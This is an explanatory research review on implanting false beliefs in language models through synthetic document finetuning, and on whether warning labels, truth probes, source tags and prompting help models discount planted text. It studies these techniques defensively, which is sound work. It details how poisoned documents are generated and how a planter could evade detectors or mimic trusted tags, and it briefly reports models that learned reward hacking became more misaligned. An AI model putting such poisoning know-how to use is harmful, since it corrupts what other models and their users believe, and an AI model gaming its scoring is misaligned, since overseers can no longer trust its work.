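Synthetic document finetuning further trains a model on many AI-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Rowan Wang and colleagues introduced it on Anthropic's research blog in April 2025. They found that the resulting models usually behaved as if the claim were true, even when it was false. One use they proposed was replacing a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors. But a model may repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else.

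In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. They wrote 24 false facts and sorted them into four classes by how plausible a model would find them. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends.

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
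| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs before they took effect |

The last class provides the weakest evidence about implanting, because the model often favoured the false version before any training. The real events were surprising, so a version in which they never happened seemed more likely.

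For each fact, the researchers started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. In the description for one egregious fact, professional bakers heat their ovens to 450°F for cakes (the usual figure is 350°F) and put frozen butter in the batter. An AI model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news stories, proposed specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them. This produced about 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80 per fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. In most experiments, they implanted one fact at a time.

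They compared the result with two methods that use less compute. A persuasive system prompt gives the model instructions before a conversation, and mechanistic editing changes selected parameters to replace one association with another.

### How deep the beliefs go

The tests of generality checked whether the false fact showed up in answers to questions that didn't mention it. A model with the cake belief had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The tests of robustness challenged the belief directly, for example by asking the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, or by having it debate for four rounds with another model that argued against the fact.

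A separate AI model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The scores therefore measure how often a model's answers fit the implanted fact, not how confident the model is in it. A model that gives 450°F a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 could both recommend it every time.

Mechanistic editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often dropped them when challenged. The finetuned models used the false facts and defended all but some of the egregious ones. The model with the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

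The Kansas vote shows the difference between prompting and finetuning. In reality, 59% of voters rejected the amendment. The researchers told both models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, but the finetuned model answered that "according to verified information" it had passed, 52% to 48%.

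### Labelling the documents as false

Slocum and colleagues showed the original Llama model 40 synthetic documents for each fact and asked how realistic they looked. It rated most sets as highly synthetic, often almost as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning at the top. After training, the model rated the documents on the subject it was trained on as more realistic than before, and for some plausible facts it rated them as more realistic than real web pages.

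The researchers then put the warning in the training data, beginning every document with a statement that it was synthetic and that somebody had inserted it to make models believe something false. In a stronger version, they also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts of the document were wrong. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. A more conspicuous label, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. But when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and said that the contents were false.

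The models' answers moved a long way toward the claim. Under the calculation for planted documents, their confidence should have returned to the prior, or fallen below it because the warning also said the claim was false.

The apparent authority of the sources made no clear difference to how much the models believed the documents when the researchers rewrote them so that the people and institutions were well known, fictional but believable, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, though these rewrites changed more of the text than the changes to sources did and often made it blander.

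The researchers started with poor documents, which had contradictions and unfilled gaps such as "[Name Here]", and improved one feature at a time. Making the documents agree with the false story, or state it more directly, strengthened the models' belief in it a good deal, while making them more realistic did little. The documents agreed only because they came from one description and one pipeline, yet they affected belief as much as many independent sources should have.

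How plausible the claim was before training also mattered. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. A rational believer would also need more evidence for a less likely claim. So the models respond to how well a claim fits what they already know, but hardly to who is making it.

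### Telling the model about the technique

The researchers also tested the effect of general knowledge about synthetic document finetuning. In one version, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the blog post by Wang and colleagues before implanting any facts. In another, they put the post in the system prompt of a model that had already been trained on a false fact. Neither changed how often the models' answers agreed with the implanted facts.

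That result is less damning than the one for labelled documents. The blog post said that developers can implant beliefs, but it gave the model no reason to think that its belief about cakes had been implanted. On Sturgeon's account, the model therefore had nothing specific to revise.

Other prompts came closer to supplying the connection. One told the model to scrutinise its knowledge before answering, another added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief, and a third said that it had been finetuned to believe something false. Belief fell slightly as the prompts gave more information. A well-calibrated model would probably have lowered its confidence by more than these models seem to have, because the prompts came with a question about the implanted fact and told the model to doubt its answer, which is a strong hint that this belief was the false one. A tiny reduction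 would be correct if the model had no idea which of its beliefs was false.

The models were also poor at identifying the implanted fact themselves. When Slocum and colleagues asked models what false information they had recently learned, some mentioned the right subject, but they did this about as often when asked about *true* information. They were probably naming whatever the training had made prominent. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a short tag that the model was not trained to predict almost eliminated these mentions. Asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs worked better, because the synthetic documents often described their own claims as surprising.

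Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in implanted false facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted six such facts in Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while questioning the reliability of its knowledge. The model changed sides within its reasoning at most about 10% of the time, and for the more plausible facts it usually changed from the true version to the false one. In one case it wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes and then settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning rarely rewards a model for criticising its own deeply held beliefs.

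Contrary evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. But when a search returned the false version to the original model, that model accepted it about as readily, even though it had known the truth. The models were deferring to whatever authoritative text was in front of them, so a planted page in the search results can overturn a correct belief as easily as a search can correct a planted one.

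### Why a recognised falsehood still takes hold

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for why the warnings failed. Models may not judge documents during training, although they can when asked, or they may recognise the documents as false and absorb the claims anyway.

The first explanation fits how training works, because the penalty for a wrong prediction doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If a document gives the temperature as 450°F, "450" is the correct prediction even if the document is labeled fake in its first line.

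However, the warning comes before the false claim, so the model's internal states when it reaches the claim could reflect the warning. The labels also weakened belief in the egregious facts, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored them. This favours the second explanation, or a mixture of the two, in which the warning registers but is too weak to matter unless the model's other knowledge also counts against the claim. To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to examine the model's internal states while it trains on labelled documents.

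One kind of training did prevent the model from believing the false story. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations between a user and an assistant, each beginning with a system prompt that set out the story, said it was false, and told the assistant to pretend it was true. When the prompt was removed after training, the model no longer sided with the implanted facts. Neither the conversational format nor the instruction to pretend was enough alone. Conversations with just a warning protected the model only against egregious facts. Ordinary documents with the instruction to pretend stopped it from believing egregious facts and weakened its belief in others, but some beliefs still took hold.

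Slocum and colleagues think that training in this case changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation may also be part of the cause: a model readily gives false answers when told to pretend, so the prompt already made the assistant's replies easy to predict and left little for training to change. This can't fully explain the result, because the longer warnings also contained a summary of the false story, yet they didn't stop the model from adopting plausible claims.

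### What probes can detect

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside the models. They used two kinds of truth probes, which estimate whether a model represents a statement as true.

The standard probe was trained on 200 true and false statements about ordinary matters, such as whether a certain Colombian airline is a company, and then applied to the true and false versions of each implanted fact. For most of the facts that were not egregious, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It did the same for prompted models, which often abandoned the false facts when challenged, so a model can pass this test without having a lasting belief.

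The second probe was a stricter test because its training included implanted facts. The researchers used synthetic documents to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects with no implanted facts. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every subject. Since the probe had to classify the true implanted facts as true, it couldn't succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic text.

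This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all five events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. The researchers also trained the probe without the true implanted facts, so that it could use traces of synthetic text as well. That version caught more of the events before the cutoff but still missed all of those after it.

The probe could therefore distinguish most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but that doesn't mean the model disbelieved them. An analysis found that the probe relied partly on whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario and partly on whether it concerned something normal or unusual. The second clue probably came from the synthetic documents' frequent use of words for surprise. Someone writing such documents could remove it by using plainer language.

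The probe's failures matter for selective adjustment, in which a model lowers its confidence only in the beliefs that probably rest on doubtful text. The probe worked best on claims that conflict with general knowledge, which a model has other reasons to doubt, and worst on plausible events, which are what a competent propagandist would plant. It would probably miss a false date for the end of Harnwick's toll. The probe was also an outside tool trained on labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that the model could use the same information when answering a question.

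An auditor who has the model from before and after the training has a better chance of identifying what it was trained on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines five of these false facts and finds that comparing the two versions' internal states can reveal the subject of the training. A model on its own has no earlier version to compare itself with, but the auditor could tell it which subject to doubt. Using fewer synthetic documents or mixing in unrelated text makes the traces fainter, though it can also weaken the belief.

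### From answers to decisions

A false belief matters most when a model acts on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that direct questions can be a poor guide to whether it will. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each chosen country, and trained matching models on the true capitals. They then used the models' knowledge in a guessing game, where a simple program has to pick the country's capital from eight city cards. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities. It then picks the card that best fits the answers, and can tolerate one wrong answer.

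On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time on average. In the game, they picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matching models did. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, preferred the false capital 99.6% of the time on direct questions, but its rate of false picks in the game rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%.

This seems to conflict with the finding that implanted facts affect related tasks, but the training text was very different. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents, rather than paraphrases of a single description, greatly increased the effect on related reasoning but hardly changed the answers to direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu used short statements built from templates, and most of their models were far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. The statements also contradicted something the models must have read many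 times.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. Two models with truthful training differed in this way in only about three games. The false statements had made the two capitals almost equally probable without reversing their order. A developer who checked only which answer came first would have missed a large loss of confidence in the truth.

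Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. A Qwen3.5 model trained on the posts wrote 36 accounts of the fires, and 15 of them asserted that there had been arson arrests. The count was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the requests for these accounts hadn't mentioned arson. The misleading wording about arrests had this effect even when the researchers changed the number in the posts to the correct 24, so a model that learned to doubt only the figure of 183 could still spread the rest of the story.

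A model can also pass many tests of belief in a claim without that claim shaping what it learns later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in other ways, but a prompt during training that calls the cheating acceptable can prevent the other bad behavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents meant to implant the belief that the cheating is acceptable.

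The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended it in debates, on tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. But when it learned to cheat on coding problems, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misalignment ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. In a second experiment, documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences carried over into later training as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one, though they tested only one model and one set of coding problems.

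It's therefore safer to say that the warnings failed to stop models from *acting* on the false facts in most tests than to say that the models fully believed them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that a finetuned model may be playing a role, or may hold a belief only in some contexts. The instruction to pretend worked, which is evidence against role-play in this case, since role-play seems to leave a model's ordinary answers unchanged.

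### Damage to related beliefs

Training on false documents can also make a model worse at recognising other things as made up. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this "reality drift" in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B and then asked it whether various people, companies and products were real. The invented ones were unrelated to the false facts, but the gap between the average probabilities it gave to real and invented ones still shrank from 87 percentage points to 67.

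The drift was worse after training on documents that attributed hidden habits to the model and mentioned fictitious organisations. The model's estimate of the probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53%, and its estimate for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. Reality drift also appeared in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model from 2026. A tag at the start of each document, like the one Slocum and colleagues used, removed much of the drift in the smaller model, so their models may have drifted less.

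To identify its doubtful beliefs, a model needs to tell which claims fit the rest of what it knows. Reality drift suggests that planted documents can damage this ability as well as teach the model a false claim. If so, a warning about one subject may be too narrow, because some of the harm extends beyond that subject.

### From finetuning to pretraining

The drift seems to depend on when the model is trained on the false documents. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text and then turn it into an assistant through further training. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents between these stages. The finished assistant gave the organisations in the documents a 94–95% probability of being real, compared with 53% for a model not trained on them. But its estimate for unrelated made-up things was only 5 percentage points higher than the other model's. So training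 on false documents at this earlier stage can also make a model treat their claims as true, with much less damage to its other judgements.

The results on warnings may not carry over as neatly. Slocum and colleagues ended training with tens of thousands of documents that all agreed on one fact. In a web crawl, planted documents are scattered among billions of others, some of which may contradict them. In the experiments, the implanted beliefs usually began to appear with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the twelve on Harnwick's toll. A warning might work better against a dozen documents than against 40,000, or it might have little effect among so much other text.

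The models that Slocum and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Among them, larger models were at least as easy to mislead as smaller ones, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The experiments on Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash suggest that false documents still affect models from 2026, but those experiments did not test whether a warning would help. Slocum and colleagues expect that developers may one day train models to question their own beliefs, which could change the result.

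The labels' design may also have made them easy to ignore. Every document on a fact carried the same warning, and the ordinary web pages in the mixture would rarely have mentioned that fact. The model therefore had almost no chance to learn that claims with the warning were false more often than claims without it.

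## Teaching a model to weigh sources while it learns

A model can learn how much to trust a source from how often other text confirms its claims. Developers could arrange the training data to provide this evidence, so that a doubtful document changes the model less. They could also give each document an identifier and train the model to name it, so that it can still trace a belief to its source after training.

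### Tags that predict whether a claim is right

The idea that a model could learn to discount a source comes from *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023). They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave most of these people random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The training text consisted of definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and of questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Every definition included one of two tags, each a random string of six characters.

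In the first stage of training, one tag was reliable and the other was not. If a definition with the reliable tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra, but if a definition with the unreliable tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc fitted somebody else. Definitions and questions appeared in separate texts, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by combining information from different parts of its training data.

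The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. Some definitions had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but this time all were correct. When the researchers then asked about these aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They describe the difference, averaged over 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases, as small but significant. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did worse overall, but the gap between the tags was wider.

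During training, the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but the two kinds affected its later answers by different amounts. A discount for a doubtful source should work this way. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary next-token training had taught the model something about how to learn.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. This may be because a model has to know facts such as that Socrates never lived in Britain to recognise that a definition is wrong. The effect also grew with the reliability of the tags. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct ones with the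 bad tag, even though its training included questions that showed which definitions were correct.

In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for names outright, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one, which doesn't fit the other results. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they merged the two stages. Perhaps the first stage made the model less responsive to both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. If so, the model had learned which source to distrust better than which to trust, and a planter could avoid the discount by using a format that was new to the model.

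### How a tag can change what a model absorbs

To explain the effect, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked at gradients. For each piece of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to predict that text better. If the gradients of two texts point in similar directions, learning one text also helps the model predict the other.

The researchers took second-stage definitions that the model had not yet trained on and measured how closely the gradient of each one aligned with the gradients of the questions about the same alias. The alignment was closer for definitions with the reliable tag. So when the model learned from such a definition that xyz was Cleopatra, the same parameter update also moved it towards answering that xyz was a queen. With the unreliable tag, the model learned the sentence, but its answers to the questions changed less.

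The first stage may have produced this difference because aligning the reliable definitions with their questions helped the model predict the answers, while aligning the unreliable ones would have made its predictions worse. Training in small batches is also known to favour parameter settings at which the gradients of different examples agree, and this tendency weakens as batches get larger. The effect shrank with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each step used almost the whole dataset. But the model's accuracy also fell overall, so the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

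To check whether the model had stored the tags, the researchers also trained a probe to identify the tag on an alias's definition from the model's internal states while it answered a question. The probe failed when definitions had the usual order of tag, alias, name. The model had apparently applied the discount during learning without storing a record of it. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag, probably because the model then had to learn which tag follows which alias.

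If a developer later discovers that the "reliable" tag came from a forger, a model without a record of the tags can't pick out the beliefs it absorbed too readily. Weisberg raised this problem about rules that change a belief directly.

### Why credible sources made no difference to implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues had this work in mind when they varied the apparent credibility of their documents' sources and found no clear effect. The results most likely differ because each of their models was trained on tens of thousands of documents that agreed on one story, and no questions or other texts showed that respected institutions were right and obscure ones wrong. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets implicit meta-learning as an inference about reliability, in which the model infers whichever hypothesis about a source best explains the rest of its training data. On that interpretation,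 the documents about cakes and Roman concrete contained no evidence about which sources were reliable.

Models could have learned about institutions earlier, from the web, and they seem to have learned something. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media when both were in the prompt. But repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. With 40,000 documents on one fact, repetition may have outweighed any effect of the source. The tags also had only a small effect even under ideal conditions, with one short definition per alias, so a similar effect could easily go unnoticed among beliefs already close to their maximum.

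A label's wording may matter less than how reliable the documents carrying it have been. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model was better at giving the right name after "is" than after "is not", but no better at answering questions about facts such as the person's country. A plain denial therefore had at most a partial effect. To test whether a track record has more effect, researchers could first train a model on labelled documents that other texts contradict, then add a new false fact under the same label.

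### Web addresses and quality scores

Random tags and aliases are simplified versions of the source information that real training data already has. Most documents in a web crawl come with a web address, and developers can put it in front of the text. This is called metadata conditioning, where metadata means information about a document, such as its source, topic or quality.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, began each document with its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The model could use the address but was not trained to predict it. They left the addresses out for the last 10%. Without this last step, a model scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions asked without an address, compared with 42.7% for a model with ordinary training.

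With both steps, a model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average score of an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. Users could also partly control the model by starting the prompt with a web address, and even made-up addresses could improve its performance. On common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content.

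These gains show that the model learned faster and associated addresses with kinds of text, but not that its confidence in a claim matched the reliability of the source. A model can learn to predict 4chan posts well whether or not it treats them as true. Gao and colleagues measured general ability and harmful language, but did not test whether the model was less confident in claims it had seen only on unreliable sites. They conclude from experiments with scrambled addresses that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Grouping could help a model learn a source's record, but it does not by itself separate reliable sources from unreliable ones.

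A document tag can change when a model expresses a belief without weakening the belief itself. When Slocum and colleagues put a short tag on their documents, the model mentioned the implanted fact less often in unrelated conversations but still gave the false answer when asked about it. Someone who counted only the unrelated mentions would have wrongly concluded that the tag had weakened the belief.

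Metadata conditioning can also make a model worse at recognising what kind of text it has been given. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Half of the training strings came with labels that fully or partly identified the grammar. They then gave the models the start of an unlabelled string to complete. The table shows how often the completed strings were grammatical.

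| Symbols given | No labels in training | Full labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

Probes showed the same pattern. Given a short prompt, the model trained with full labels could not identify the grammar, though the model trained without labels could. Averaged over all positions, labels in training improved predictions only if the model also had them when tested, and measurements of calibration error supported this conclusion. Artificial grammars are very different from web text, but the result is a concern for trust because a question such as one about Harnwick's toll is short and comes without a web address.

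A label that describes quality seems closer to what a model needs. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic rater's scores for the educational value of web pages. With a score in tenths of a point before each document, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Whole-number scores, which took only three values, gave no speed-up. Combining the finer scores with web addresses gave no lasting benefit over using either alone.

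A "synthetic" or "not synthetic" tag would be coarser than those whole-number scores. But the scores did help when Fan and colleagues put them *after* the document and trained the model to predict them. The model then had to judge quality from the text, and it might be able to do the same for an unlabelled page. Educational value is still a poor proxy for truth, since a planted document can read like a textbook.

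*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, suggests that capable models trained with document metadata could become good at this, but notes that existing models trained this way are small proofs of concept.

### Training a model to name its source

A model that can name the document behind an answer can reassess that document when it gets more information, so it doesn't need to have judged the document correctly in advance. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to name its sources in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*.

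The researchers made 100,000 short documents out of facts about invented people, with each fact in only one document. Each document had an identifier built from the first letters of surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They further trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all of the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and cite the supporting document. The main test used questions about the other half, which the model had seen with their identifiers but had never practised citing.

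The model failed this test when the identifier appeared once, at the start or the end of the document. It had probably linked the identifier to the whole document and couldn't recall it from a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, and the model's first choice of document was right for 47% of its correct answers. But repetition made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model could also learn to cite from an identifier at the end if it recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which makes every answer longer. Both methods required training on several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

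*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved on to real text, including Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, with titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each passage was almost useless. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the citations from a model with 7 billion parameters were correct. The researchers then had other models write practice questions. Some were about the contents of a named document, and others required an answer that cited the right titles. Training on these questions raised the figure to 32.6%. The practice material was seven times the length of the original text, so in this case a great deal of synthetic text helped a model keep track of its sources.

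Repeating the training text did not replace the practice questions. In a test on made-up documents, extra passes over the same text raised the model's success at naming a document it was shown in full from 27% to 75%, but its success at naming the source of its own answers fell from 8% to 6%. With the practice questions, its success at citing its own sources reached 54%. The model may have guessed some of these sources from the titles, but it still cited the right document about 40% of the time when the title offered few clues.

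When citations are this unreliable, a fabricated source should lower a model's confidence only partway. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the Harnwick toll ended in 1783 and cites a document that turns out to be fabricated. If the citation is right, that document is the model's only source, and without it the model would be 1% confident. Its confidence should therefore fall to 1% if its citations are always right. If only a third of them are right, it should fall to about 60%, since ⅓ × 0.01 + ⅔ × 0.9 ≈ 0.60.

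Naming one document is also not enough when a belief has several sources. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem by putting each fact in a single document. A model trained on twelve documents about the toll could name one that turns out to be fabricated and still be unable to tell whether the other eleven support the date. It would need a rough count of the documents and information about whether they had a common origin.

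### When the label replaces the content

When a label is almost always right during training, a model can learn to rely on it and little else. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (November 2026), Jia and Wu trained three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In every question, "Reward: 5" stood next to the correct option and "Reward: 0" next to the others. They then moved the high score to a wrong option. The models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained on the same questions without scores.

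Training with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" had the same effect, so the models had learned to rely on the label because of its record rather than its meaning, as Pythia had with random tags. This reliance also carried over to other labels. A model trained on reward scores followed a misplaced "Quality: High" 80% of the time. Telling two of the models to ignore the annotation made almost no difference.

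An ordinary test, without labels, would have missed the problem on common-sense questions. The models still answered 72–78% of them correctly on average, so they still had the knowledge that they failed to use when a label was present. The damage was more visible on mathematics problems, where accuracy without labels fell from above 80% to between 32% and 41%.

Following a label that has always been right is reasonable as long as it stays right. Following an imperfect label can also be reasonable. If a model answers 91% of four-option questions correctly, a label is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the label has about a 64% chance of being correct when the two disagree. But the model should be much less sure than usual in those cases, and it should stop following the label once the label starts to fail. When Jia and Wu trained models with perfect labels, the models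 had no examples of failure to learn from. Models trained with less reliable labels followed them less. On one set of science questions, a model followed misplaced labels 95% of the time after training with perfect labels, and 5% of the time after training with labels that were right half the time.

These labels appeared next to the answer options in the prompt, unlike a tag on a training document. Some of the tendency may also have existed before the training, since a model trained only on general instructions followed the misplaced label 60% of the time. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) similarly found that two models with no special training moved towards a predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question, even after the prompt stated that the predictor was right 0% of the time.

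Still, Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw the same pattern with document tags that were 95% reliable, so developers who add trust labels should expect it. Someone who plants documents in the training data could then do more harm by copying a trusted source's mark than if there were no marks at all. Developers could reduce the risk by including some trusted documents that are wrong and some distrusted ones that are right, with enough other evidence for the model to tell which are which. They could also move labels around in testing, as Jia and Wu did, to see whether the content still affects the model's answers.

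### What a "synthetic" tag would have to do

A "synthetic" tag can work as an undercutting defeater only if it accurately indicates something that affects reliability, and whether an AI system wrote the text is loosely related to reliability at best. If most tagged documents are faithful rewrites of good sources, a model that learns from how accurate tagged documents have been will trust them almost fully, including planted documents with the same tag. Separate tags for faithful rewrites, unchecked AI writing and known planted documents would be more informative.

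A missing tag can also mislead a model. Suppose 10% of the documents on a subject are planted, and a detector tags 72% of the planted documents and no others. Only about 3% of the untagged documents are then planted, so a model would be right to trust untagged text more than before. A planter who can test documents against the detector would use only the ones it misses, and all of them would receive that extra trust.

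The tag would also have to apply to particular claims. An AI-written travel page may be right about which country Harnwick is in and wrong about its toll, so a single rating for the page would be too low for the country or too high for the toll. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits work on an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with identifying this as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating. The random tags avoided this problem because each definition made only one claim. Khalifa and colleagues' difficulty with identifiers suggests that, in longer documents, a model may never learn to associate a tag at the top with the individual facts. Because the number of independent sources matters so much, a tag that showed which documents share an origin would be more useful than one that gave only their type.

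Finally, the model has to be able to use the tag when it answers. A discount applied during training may be enough if the tag's reliability never comes into question. If later news does change how reliable a tag seems, the model has to recall which tags supported a belief, work out how much support would remain without them, and adjust its confidence to match. Learn2Discern distinguishes misjudging a source from judging it correctly but failing to act on that judgment. The second kind of failure can be large, as it was in the models that followed a predictor with a stated accuracy of 0%. Getting a model to state the resulting confidence takes further training.

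## Prompting a model to reconsider what it learned

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, but they can tell it that some of its sources were bad and ask it to reconsider. The model then has to set those sources aside and work out what the remaining evidence supports. In experiments that put the evidence in the prompt, models often managed only the first step.

### Losing a reason and losing the conclusion

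Suppose a user shows a model a travel page and a photograph of Harnwick's account book, and both indicate that the town's toll ended in 1783. If the user then withdraws the travel page, the model should still answer 1783, because the account book is enough to support that date.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models on cases like this. In their simplest task, the model must pick whichever of three candidates has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In the matching cases, somebody else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

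The models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay. They often dropped the candidate along with the priority. A model that always switched to the better of the other two candidates would score 100% on the first kind of case and 0% on the second. Qwen3-14B came fairly close, with 100% and 17.1%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.8% and 91.1%, so not every model makes this mistake.

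The gap also appeared on two sets of logic problems. On one, the models were right 81.3% of the time when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay. On the other, the figures were 42.3% and 28.6%. These problems were hard for the models even before the withdrawal, when they got 63% and 53% right. On a fourth task, which involved tracking changing situations, the models did slightly better when the answer should stay.

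People in retraction experiments tend to make the opposite mistake and keep a conclusion after losing the reason for it. Doyle's program avoids both mistakes by checking whether any of its recorded reasons for a belief still holds. A language model's context contains the whole conversation, including the withdrawn statement and the model's earlier answer, and nothing forces the model to work out its answer again from only the information that still stands.

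### Instructions, written reasoning and finetuning

Telling a model to reassess the evidence helps only a little. Park and colleagues tried several instructions on five of the models. In cases where the model should keep its answer, asking it to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points. A general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points, and a further prompt to reconsider lowered it by 1.4. On the task with three candidates, the request to review the evidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points, but the general request raised it by 7.0, so most of the benefit there may have come from telling the model to be careful.

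Having the models write a brief reason before answering made a much larger difference. On the same task, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same, and hardly changed when the answer should change. In some of the remaining mistakes, the model misread the withdrawal. It treated a candidate that had lost priority as eliminated and compared only the other two. A model told that somebody planted its documents on the toll could make a similar mistake by ruling out 1783.

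All ten models date from 2025 or earlier and have at most 32 billion parameters. The researchers also asked for only short reasoning, so a newer model that reasons at length may do better.

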